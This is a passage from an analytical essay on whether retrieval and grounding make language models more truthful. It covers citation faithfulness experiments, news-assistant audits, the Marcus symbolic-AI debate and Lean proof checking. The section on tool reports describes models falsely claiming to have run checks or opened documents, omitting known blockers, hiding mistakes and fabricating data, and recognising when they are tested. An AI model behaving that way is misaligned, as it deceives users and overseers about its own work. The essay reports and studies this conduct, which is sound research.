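Without retrieval, a model has to reconstruct references from memory, and it can produce a convincing title for an article that doesn't exist. Search removes most of these errors because the model can copy the address of a page it has just found. It is less effective at preventing citations of real pages that don't support the claim, as the HalluHard results on research questions showed.

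*When fluency outpaces provenance* describes SourceCheckup, a project that tested whether the sources cited in medical answers supported the statements attached to them. Here too, answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model used retrieval.

The widest audit of news answers comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* lists the main results:

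- 45% of answers had at least one significant problem of any kind.
- 31% had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions.
- 20% had major problems of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information.

Sourcing therefore failed more often than accuracy did, and much of that was due to Gemini. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants. If the broadcasters graded equal numbers of answers from each, the other three averaged about 17%. ASIS also reports that the share of answers with significant problems, among those to the BBC's own questions, fell from 51% in a study published in February 2025 to 37% in the later one.

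The broadcasters have a stake in the outcome because assistants compete with them for audiences, and the products have changed since 2025. The audit also didn't test the assistants without search, so it shows which problems remained but not how much grounding had helped. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* similarly found that all eight AI search engines it tested were bad at citing news.

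Audits can also miss what users see, because researchers often query a model through its API, the interface for other programs, which is easier to automate. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that the API's citations matched ChatGPT's more often by website than by exact page. Auditors need the exact page to check whether a source supports a claim.

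### How a citation can come after the answer

In some systems, the model writes an answer and a separate program then looks for pages that agree with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that such citations cannot reflect how the model arrived at the answer. They also suspected that models which write answers and citations together sometimes answer from memory, then attach a retrieved document that seems to match. They call this post-rationalisation.

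Suppose a model has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and it retrieves two documents, one that identifies Berlin as the capital and one about its nightlife. The model may cite the first document because it took the answer from it, or because the document matches what the model had already learned. The output is the same in both cases. If the model chooses citations only by matching words, it may also cite the nightlife document.

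Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. This is stricter than faithfulness to a source, which requires only that the statement and the source agree.

### Planting words in another document

To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, had trained to cite sources. The model answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked again. The bare phrase gave the model no good reason to cite that document, yet it often did:

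- 12% of the time when the document was a random one.
- 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but had not cited it.
- 55% when the model had already cited the document for something else.

The test lacked a control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added runs without the planted words. The control mattered most for passages the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. Without planting, the model cited all of these passages somewhere in its new answer. With planting, it cited 79% to 90% of them, so planting did not raise the citation rate for these passages.

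In their main measure, Wallat and colleagues avoid this problem by planting a four-word phrase in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. The model then cited that passage for the planted phrase in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 2.9% on a set drawn from web pages. These rates are far below 57%, but the studies used different models, and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the phrase reappeared.

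In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

This shows that a model can cite a passage because of a few matching words. The model may have recalled the answer from memory or read it in the Ledger article, but in both cases it credited the wrong passage.

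Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers even when the cited source was wrong. This training gave the agents no incentive to cite more carefully. All the models received the same passages. Two agents misplaced citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. The experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but probably not one of seven or more.

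### Changing the fact in the document

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes a more direct test. It took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the new value had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had answered from memory.

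| Model | Claims from memory | Of these, with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

All but the two smallest models cited a passage for nearly every claim they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages, so readers could not tell from a citation where a claim came from. The two smallest models cited far less often for both kinds of claim.

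These percentages depend on how implausible the false value is. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Some of the answers from memory were therefore a reaction to a document that looked wrong. A model may also rely on memory when the document agrees with it but follow the document when it has been altered, which this test would miss. The rate may not keep rising with model size, since the much larger models in Jeripity Venkata's experiments usually adopted the false sentence.

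The 14-billion-parameter model did better in about a quarter of its records, where it gave both the passage's value and the one it had memorized, and flagged that the source seemed to be wrong. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this.

Abbas and colleagues also tried the usual automatic check, a classifier that judges whether a passage implies a claim. It did no better than chance at distinguishing claims made from memory and claims based on the passages, because it missed changed numbers. The researchers had removed the original value from every passage. None of the 35 passages that the 7-billion-parameter model cited for claims from memory contained the date it gave, so searching each passage for the date would have exposed every one. The removal also rules out the researchers' own explanation for the result, that a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with it. Their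 explanation does apply to ordinary documents, where the cited page does contain the claim and no check of support can show whether the model used it.

Removing a document is another way to test its influence. *ProvenAI* (2026) treats a source as influential if the answer or the citations change when it is removed. This works poorly when the model learned the fact in training or another passage repeats it, because the answer then stays the same even if the model used the removed document. In Abbas and colleagues' comparison, removing one passage at a time correctly ranked claims by origin only 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed word with and without the documents raised this to 79% on average.

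That is still not accurate enough to act on, because few claims come from memory. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and a detector catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging a quarter of the other 920. It flags 56 claims correctly and 230 incorrectly, so about four out of five warnings are false.

### Whether citing an unused source is dishonest

Abbas and colleagues distinguish corroborative citations, which point to evidence for a claim, from contributive ones, which point to what produced it. A historian who cites a standard work for a date she already knew is not lying, because readers take the footnote as a place to check the date. If users read a model's citations the same way, a supporting source serves its purpose even if the model never used it. Wallat and colleagues are stricter, arguing that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out.

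A citation can mislead readers about how a model reached its answer even when the source exists and supports the claim, especially when sources disagree. Suppose a model learned in training that Ilse Marrow directs Corran Observatory. A search returns an old page that lists her as director and a newer one that reports her retirement. If the model cites the old page because it matches what it learned in training, the reader will wrongly assume that the model weighed the search results.

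Instructions also affect what a citation means. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to answer using only the numbered passages, so a citation given under that rule does imply that the answer came from the cited passage. But none of these experiments shows that a model can distinguish recalling a fact from reading it, so crediting the wrong source may be an honest mistake.

### Reports about searches and tools

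Misreporting what a tool did is harder to excuse, because the results are usually in the model's prompt. In *An Epistemic Failure*, Tow (2026) describes asking ChatGPT to examine documents on the author's own website. ChatGPT blamed blocked crawlers or server restrictions for its failure to reach some pages, although the pages were online. It then gave footnoted advice about documents it had not opened. This is one user's account, but it illustrates two kinds of false report. ChatGPT presented a guess about why the tool failed as fact, and its footnotes implied that it had read the documents.

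OpenAI tests for such behaviour in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. One test gives the model a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message does not acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a set of coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. These included false claims to have completed actions, run checks or had access to tools. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that its own products use to prevent deception, so the results do not measure how often users encounter such behaviour.

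In September 2026, OpenAI also disclosed six cases, outside these tests, of models hiding mistakes and making up data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*.

The next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, improved on some measures. However, OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests both models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

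Those instructions had an effect even though they gave the model no new information about the missing file. The system card's summary, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, refers to "known obstacles", so the model already had the information and left it out. This matters for the whole case for grounding, because giving the model more documents would not have helped.

Mowshowitz doubts the broader finding that the new models match GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, and Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading as this increases. If so, omissions could be more common in real use than in the tests.

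Grounding also creates more chances for this kind of error. A model without tools can falsely claim to have searched, but it has no failed searches or unopened files to conceal. An agent that makes fifty tool calls could misreport the result of any of them.

These errors are easier to catch than an unused citation, because the surrounding software can record every search and page opened. When GPT-5.6 Luna named the wrong PayPal chief executive, Walters and colleagues could see that it had opened none of the 18 results. A developer could show users the software's record, or have a program block citations to pages the model never opened. Neither would prove the model used the pages it opened, but users would no longer depend on the model's own account of the search.

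Search has made invented references much rarer, but cited pages still don't reliably support the claims they are cited for. A reader also has almost no way to tell whether a model used the page it cites, so premise 6 is the least secure of the six where it concerns use.

### Whether citations help readers check answers

Citations can expose errors only if people check them. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands described checking the references models gave them, including each source's reliability and methods. One preferred Perplexity because it shows its sources. Checking gave the doctors "a sense of security".

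Whether readers are right to feel secure depends on what they check. A study the model cites may appear in a reputable journal and still not support the model's claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that a source can support a claim but be unsuitable for the reader's purpose, for example because it is out of date or concerns a different group of patients. Many readers also lack the time, expertise or database access to check these things. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warns that invented or misattributed references can create a false sense of legitimacy for patients, even those who try to verify what they read.

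Search may make it less useful to check only that each reference is real. On HalluHard's research questions, this check would have caught about 37% of GPT-5.2's faulty claims when the model worked without search, and about 12% when it used search. The model made fewer faulty claims with search, but finding most of them required reading the source.

Interviews and reviews cannot establish whether citations increase readers' trust more than they help readers check answers. Researchers could show people the same answers with supporting citations, irrelevant citations or no citations, then record how much they trust each answer and which links they open. If irrelevant citations raised trust as much as supporting ones, readers would be responding to the presence of a link rather than to the evidence in the source.

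## The 2020 case for symbolic knowledge and what became of it

The six premises concern what grounding does for existing models. In 2020, some researchers made a broader case for structured knowledge, arguing that AI built on neural networks alone would never become reliable, however large the networks grew. If they were right, developers will always need something like a knowledge graph; otherwise, better models might eventually make grounding unnecessary.

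### What Marcus predicted

The best-known statement of this view is *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which criticised GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. Marcus argued that AI systems must build detailed, structured internal models of the world, reason over them, and draw on substantial knowledge of how the world works. Otherwise, he wrote, "they will forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right without understanding them and being unreliable when circumstances differ from the training data. His standard was "robust" AI, which applies its knowledge as flexibly and reliably as an ordinary adult does but need not be superhuman.

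Marcus showed what he meant by giving GPT-2 the start of a passage and letting it continue.

| What the passage described | How GPT-2 continued |
|---|---|
| Someone left clothes at the dry cleaner's and has not collected them. Where are they? | "at my mom's house" |
| Two of six frogs leave a log and three join. How many are there now? | "seventeen" |
| A glass bottle of water breaks. What will the water probably do? | "roll" |
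| Someone dresses a raccoon to look like a skunk. What will it be? | "a skunk" |

GPT-2 usually produced the right kind of word, such as a place or a number, but lost track of the facts. Marcus blamed GPT-2's lack of any explicit record of individual things and how they change.

His remedy was symbol manipulation, in which a program applies rules to variables that can stand for any value. He illustrated its advantage with a small neural network that learns to copy binary numbers. If the network trains only on even numbers, which all end in 0, it typically outputs 1110 when given 1111. A program containing the rule f(x) = x copies 1111 correctly, because the rule doesn't depend on earlier examples.

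Marcus proposed four steps:

1. Build neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbol manipulation.
2. Build large stores of knowledge on top of partly built-in frameworks for time, space and causality.
3. Develop tools for reasoning over that knowledge.
4. Develop systems that construct and update a model of a situation from text or images, such as what each character in a play knows at each moment.

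He wanted knowledge that went well beyond the triples in most knowledge graphs. A triple can record that Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky, but it cannot easily express that when a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape, other things being equal.

The opposing view also developed in 2020. In May, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was far larger and much more capable than GPT-2. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took this as evidence that neural networks gain new abilities as developers give them more data and computing power, without needing a different design.

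Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that year that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. People sometimes confuse this claim with Marcus's, but it is about grounding in the philosophers' sense. Adding a knowledge graph would not resolve their objection, because its triples are more symbols that still need connecting to the world. Even if a model passed every test of reliability, that would not settle whether they were right.

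### Cyc as a model for trustworthy AI

Three years later, in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Doug Lenat and Marcus proposed teaching AI with curated facts and rules of thumb, from which an inference engine would draw conclusions. Their example was Cyc, a system Lenat began in 1984 and spent decades filling with hand-coded common sense. Cyc holds more than 25 million axioms, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). Given the rules that daughters are children, that parents love their children and that people smile when they see someone they love, it can conclude that a parent will smile on seeing a daughter.

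Lenat and Marcus list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, several of which are close to honesty as defined here. It should know what it does and doesn't know, and should not present wild guesses as confidently as well-supported conclusions. It should distinguish being unable to reach a conclusion from being able to conclude that a claim is false. A system fails to do this when it treats a claim as false because it is missing from a graph. It should also be able to trace each answer back through every step to the source of each fact.

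Lenat and Marcus admit that a logical language rich enough to express anything people say in English makes inference far too slow, which is why most symbolic systems use simpler forms such as knowledge graphs. They say that Cyc has ways around this. They also concede that nearly everything people know is true only by default, so new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable when the system drew it.

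They also wanted to keep language models, and proposed a hybrid. They tried having GPT-3 translate an English question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's formal language. The translation looked right at first, but according to Scientific American, it contained errors, including making the date the thing that touched the object. An inference engine that starts from such a translation will answer a different question from the one asked, even though its reasoning is correct.

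The case for symbolic knowledge therefore bundles together four claims, which have fared differently:

- **Capability:** AI needs symbolic knowledge to solve hard problems at all.
- **Reliability:** AI needs it to solve them dependably.
- **Curation:** people must write or approve that knowledge in advance.
- **Usefulness:** neural networks work better with symbolic tools than without them.

### Capability came without the knowledge bases

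In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander gave Marcus's prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 (*My Bet*, 2022). It passed five of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed under strict scoring, and seven under lenient scoring. Alexander scored it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. It now placed the clothes at the dry cleaner's. Alexander also tried similar prompts to check that OpenAI had not simply fed it the published examples.

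This was an informal test of 15 prompts, which Alexander graded himself. Some of the remaining failures came from the wording of the prompts. When asked to continue a passage about keys left in a pub, the model put them in the speaker's purse, but it answered correctly when Alexander turned the passage into a direct question. Alexander argued that these examples could not show whether Marcus was wrong about intelligence in general, because the next model usually answered them correctly. Marcus complained in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that Alexander had portrayed him as claiming that GPT's failures proved statistical AI was a dead end.

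The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models…*, admitted that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do, though he did not see how they could become omniscient. He also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one. Courts soon punished lawyers for briefs they had written with ChatGPT's help.

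By late 2026, sentences about frogs and laundry had long stopped being a useful test of language models. The models were writing large programs, and in October and November they proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. Marcus wrote in 2026 that the first of his four steps had "already come to pass" and that the other three would follow in time. If nobody has yet built the knowledge stores, reasoning tools and situation models, then AI reached its present abilities without them, which counts against the capability claim.

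One could defend the claim by saying that the networks have developed structured internal models by themselves. Marcus allowed in 2020 that a network might turn out to manipulate symbols internally, and said he would count that as a victory for both symbols and networks. That makes it very hard for any neural network's success to refute the need for symbols. But this defense doesn't save his forecast, because he also wrote that expecting such models to emerge from larger training sets was "like waiting for a miracle".

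In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) reviewed three abilities that researchers had long taken as evidence that the human mind uses symbols: combining known parts in new ways, producing unlimited new structures, and learning rules from a few examples. They found that modern networks show all three to a considerable degree. Even GPT-2's output was more novel than Marcus's examples suggest, since about 67% of its sentences had a grammatical structure not found in its training data.

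They still see a role for symbols. The networks learned from language, mathematics and code, which symbolic systems produced, and logic and grammar still describe the problems that a mind or a network has to solve. They think the networks' inner workings probably fall somewhere between running a symbolic program and having nothing to do with one. Networks also need trillions of words of training, while a person learns a language from perhaps 10 to 100 million. So symbols may yet explain how the models work, but developers did not have to supply a store of symbolic knowledge to get this far.

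### Reliability is still unsettled

Marcus has the stronger case on reliability, which was the standard he originally set. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, from November 2026, he repeated his warning that language models are unreliable and cited studies in which companies got little return on their spending. Poor returns can have many causes, so direct tests are better evidence. In one such test, the HalluHard benchmark, two leading models with web search still made unsupported or false claims about a third of the time.

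Those results show that models are unreliable, but not that a lack of symbolic knowledge is the cause or that adding it would fix them. Models have also become much more reliable without it. In OpenAI's tests of biographies, GPT-5 made far fewer false claims than o3 even with browsing off. If models had a permanent limit, factual errors should stop falling as models improve, and they have not clearly stopped.

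In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that purely neural models have "perhaps fundamentally irreparable" limits. They cite studies in which models failed to carry out long procedures accurately, and point out that a network can always assign some probability to an output that breaks a rule. The second argument is better, because the studies are from 2025 or earlier and tested models that newer ones have since overtaken. A program, unlike a network, can rule out a forbidden output completely.

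But a rule guarantees only what it covers, so a model restricted to the nodes of the example graph can still give Vesmark as Marrow's country of birth. Belle and Marcus accept part of this. They note that networks trained to satisfy logical rules may still violate them afterwards, and they call the neurosymbolic approach "likely necessary" but not sufficient. Nobody has built a general-purpose system with the knowledge and reasoning that Marcus described, so the claim that such a system would be more reliable is untested.

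### Curated knowledge lost its monopoly

Marcus wrote in 2020 that most of an AI's knowledge would have to be learned, because the world keeps changing, though critics sometimes say he wanted people to type it all in. He wanted to build in a core covering matters such as time, space, causality and the persistence of objects. Lenat's programme, Cyc, depended much more on curation, and Marcus judged that its payoff had "not been compelling".

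Language models later learned a great deal of common sense from text, including what happens to clothes that nobody has collected, despite Lenat's seemingly good argument for writing it down. He argued that authors leave out what their readers already know, so a system that learns from text should never learn it. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told Scientific American that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea", because the rules have so many exceptions. For example, a rule that people love their children would be wrong about some parents.

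Some researchers still support curated knowledge. More than 50 met at a 2025 conference workshop to discuss what should follow Cyc, and the group included Denny Vrandečić, who founded Wikidata. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) called for an open, shared body of knowledge that people can inspect and verify, in modules that engineers can install as easily as a software library. Each item would carry its source and the context in which it holds. For example, a drug may increase a gene's activity in one setting and reduce it in another, which a bare triple such as "drug, regulates, gene" fails to capture.

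Their case is more modest than Lenat's. They acknowledge that neural networks and knowledge graphs have made great progress on many of the tasks Cyc was meant for, including translation and finding information. They recommend curated knowledge where clear rules already exist or where mistakes are costly, as in calculating income tax, and allow it to be written in unambiguous English. But they still consider curated knowledge necessary for more human-like reasoning, and cite a survey in which 61.8% of respondents thought at least half the techniques for such reasoning would need to be symbolic. The survey measured opinion and predates the mathematical results of 2026.

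They also name an obstacle to their proposal. Knowledge written in one formal language is usually hard to move to another, since nobody has a good general way to translate between such languages. Ordinary text doesn't have this problem, which is one reason developers often ground models in documents instead.

### Symbolic tools help, but who was right?

The claim that symbolic tools would be useful has held up best, and it was contested. Marcus reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called European investment in hybrid systems a "huge mistake". As late as 2025, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Scientific American that adding a symbolic, hand-crafted element was "probably a mistake". He argued that general methods using more computation have repeatedly beaten systems with human knowledge built in.

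Yet language models now routinely run code, search databases and call proof checkers. Small experiments also show gains from combining neural networks with symbolic programs. Jiayuan Mao, who worked with Kaelbling, told Scientific American that a neural network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions about objects in a scene, but only a tenth as many when a symbolic program did the reasoning. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) describe a puzzle-solver they built without a neural network. It solved 13.33% of a public set of abstract reasoning puzzles, for a few thousandths of a cent each. Combined with a leading neural system, it scored 31.53% in a related competition, which they report is better than either system alone.

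Marcus sees such combinations as vindication. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), he wrote that retrieval-augmented generation imports "symbolic techniques as I urged". *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) made a similar claim about two models that use tools. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026) argued that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is better "because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling. As evidence, Marcus cited a central file in its leaked source code, whose 3,167 lines are largely if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He also told a World Science Festival audience that the "harness", the ordinary software around a model, "is really symbolic AI".

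Critics reply that this is a much weaker claim than the original. On their reading, Marcus used to say that language models were the wrong approach and now says the right approach is language models that can run Python. If having if-then rules makes a system neurosymbolic, then almost any product that contains a neural network is neurosymbolic. Belle and Marcus say in a footnote that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a dedicated logic solver.

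Marcus had already defined "hybrid" broadly in 2020, so the charge that he moved the goalposts is only half right. His essay that year counted Google Search and the Go program AlphaGo as hybrids, and said that nothing required researchers to abandon deep learning. But he described the need for structured internal models and substantial knowledge as the essay's "strongest, most central claim", and Claude Code's if-then rules supply neither. The rules control when the model runs, what it may do and how the program handles its output. They contain nothing like a store of facts about bottles, frogs or dry cleaners.

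The leaked code also cannot show how much of Claude Code's success comes from the rules. Finding out would require running the same model with a minimal harness and a much weaker model with the full one. Even with the full harness, GPT-2 would presumably be unable to write a working program of any size. Marcus is more careful in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. He describes a hybrid robot planner that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its neural counterpart, but adds that the system was built for one purpose and that the approach is "not a panacea".

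Retrieval is the most important example for grounding, and it fits Marcus's account only loosely. A RAG system keeps its documents outside the network, where people can edit them, but a neural network usually finds the passages, another reads them, and the passages are ordinary prose. RAG's success supports keeping knowledge outside the model, but it is little evidence either way on whether that knowledge should be symbolic. In the direct comparisons, bare triples did much worse than text.

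### Whether the case for grounding falls too

If language models cannot be reliable without structured knowledge, as the 2020 prediction held, then reliable models need grounding, which supplies that knowledge. This argument for grounding is weaker now that its premise is weaker. It was also never enough to show that grounding makes models honest, because a model can misstate facts even when it has a reliable store of them, as the MASK examples with facts in the prompt showed.

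Better models also have fewer gaps in their knowledge for grounding to fill. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that the strongest models have already encoded over 95% of the facts in Wikipedia. If so, a knowledge graph made from the same facts mostly helps them recall what they have already stored. Three other arguments for grounding don't depend on gaps in a model's knowledge.

Training blends millions of documents into a language model's weights, which do not record the source of each fact. A graph or an index can store the source, date and context alongside the fact. This provenance would be useful even if the model never made a mistake, because a reader may need to know whether a figure comes from a regulator or an advertisement. But grounding provides it only if the answer really came from the cited item, and a language model's own citations do not guarantee that. An inference engine's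 citations do, because they list the facts from which it derived its conclusion.

**Currency.** Even a large model that reasons well needs an outside source for private facts and for events after its training, such as PayPal's change of chief executive. This argument is as strong for the best models of 2026 as it was for GPT-2, but it supports using documents just as much as knowledge graphs.

An outside record lets users check a model's answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 990 right. The ten false answers look just like the others, and asking the model how sure it is won't identify them unless its confidence is very well calibrated. People may also stop looking for errors as they become rarer, which makes automatic checks more valuable. Structure helps here because a program can compare a claim with a triple more easily than with a paragraph.

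All three would help people catch false or dishonest statements, but none makes the model less likely to produce them. They support grounding as a way to hold a model to account, which is not the benefit its advocates usually promise.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Software can now check some AI-written proofs of long-open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026 and put the proof into Lean, a symbolic proof checker, the next day. On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The result concerns the permanent,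 a number calculated from a grid of other numbers, and shows that the additions and multiplications needed to compute it grow faster than any polynomial as the grid grows. Both proofs came with Lean versions.

Lean is a programming language in which theorems are written as precise formal statements and a small core program checks each step of a proof. If any step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, however persuasive the accompanying prose. A mathematician therefore doesn't need to trust the model's honesty, confidence or memory to know whether the theorem holds. This guarantee is stronger than any that the grounding methods described so far can give.

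The guarantee has two conditions. The formal statement must mean what people think it means, which someone has to confirm by reading the definitions. And the conclusion is only as good as the assumptions. Mathematicians work from a few standard axioms, but Lean will accept others. Leaving out the lines that declare the names, here is a proof that Ilse Marrow was born in Vesmark:

```
axiom rule (p t c : Thing) : BornIn p t → PartOf t c → BornIn p c
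axiom fact1 : BornIn marrow kessby
axiom fact2 : PartOf kessby vesmark

theorem answer : BornIn marrow vesmark :=
  rule marrow kessby vesmark fact1 fact2
```

The first line states that anyone born in a town was born in the country the town belongs to. The proof is valid and Lean accepts it. The conclusion is false because `fact2` is false. Kessby is actually in Sundrey. Lean cannot detect this, because logic alone can't establish where a town is. But it can list every assumption the proof used, including `fact2`, so a reader knows what to look up.

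Most everyday claims are like `fact2`. We need observation to tell whether a shop is open, a drug suits a patient or a minister has resigned, and a program can at best compare the claim with somebody's record. Many everyday claims also use words with no exact definition, or rules that usually hold but have exceptions. Lenat and Marcus point out that even "every person has an older biological mother" must have exceptions, because otherwise there would have been infinitely many people. A formal proof needs all such exceptions written out in advance.

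Between these extremes are claims that a program can partly check. It can recalculate the tax due on a stated income, but cannot tell whether the taxpayer left something out. It can run a test on a piece of code, but passing it shows only that the code works on that test. Developers can make more claims checkable by separating a calculation from the facts it relies on, so that a program verifies the calculation and the user can look up the facts.

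Even in mathematics, Lean checks the theorem, not the account of how the model found it. When OpenAI released an earlier batch of results on 6 October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objected that the company had not disclosed its procedure or how often the model failed. He asked whether the model had written each proof in one attempt, with Lean checking it only at the end, or had revised it using Lean's feedback. He thought the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might only exploit Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers are easy to verify. For the local smoothing conjecture, the dates suggest that the proof came before its Lean version, though Lean could still have been used to train the model. A checked proof is valid however the model found it, so readers who want to know how it did so have to rely on what OpenAI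 chooses to report.
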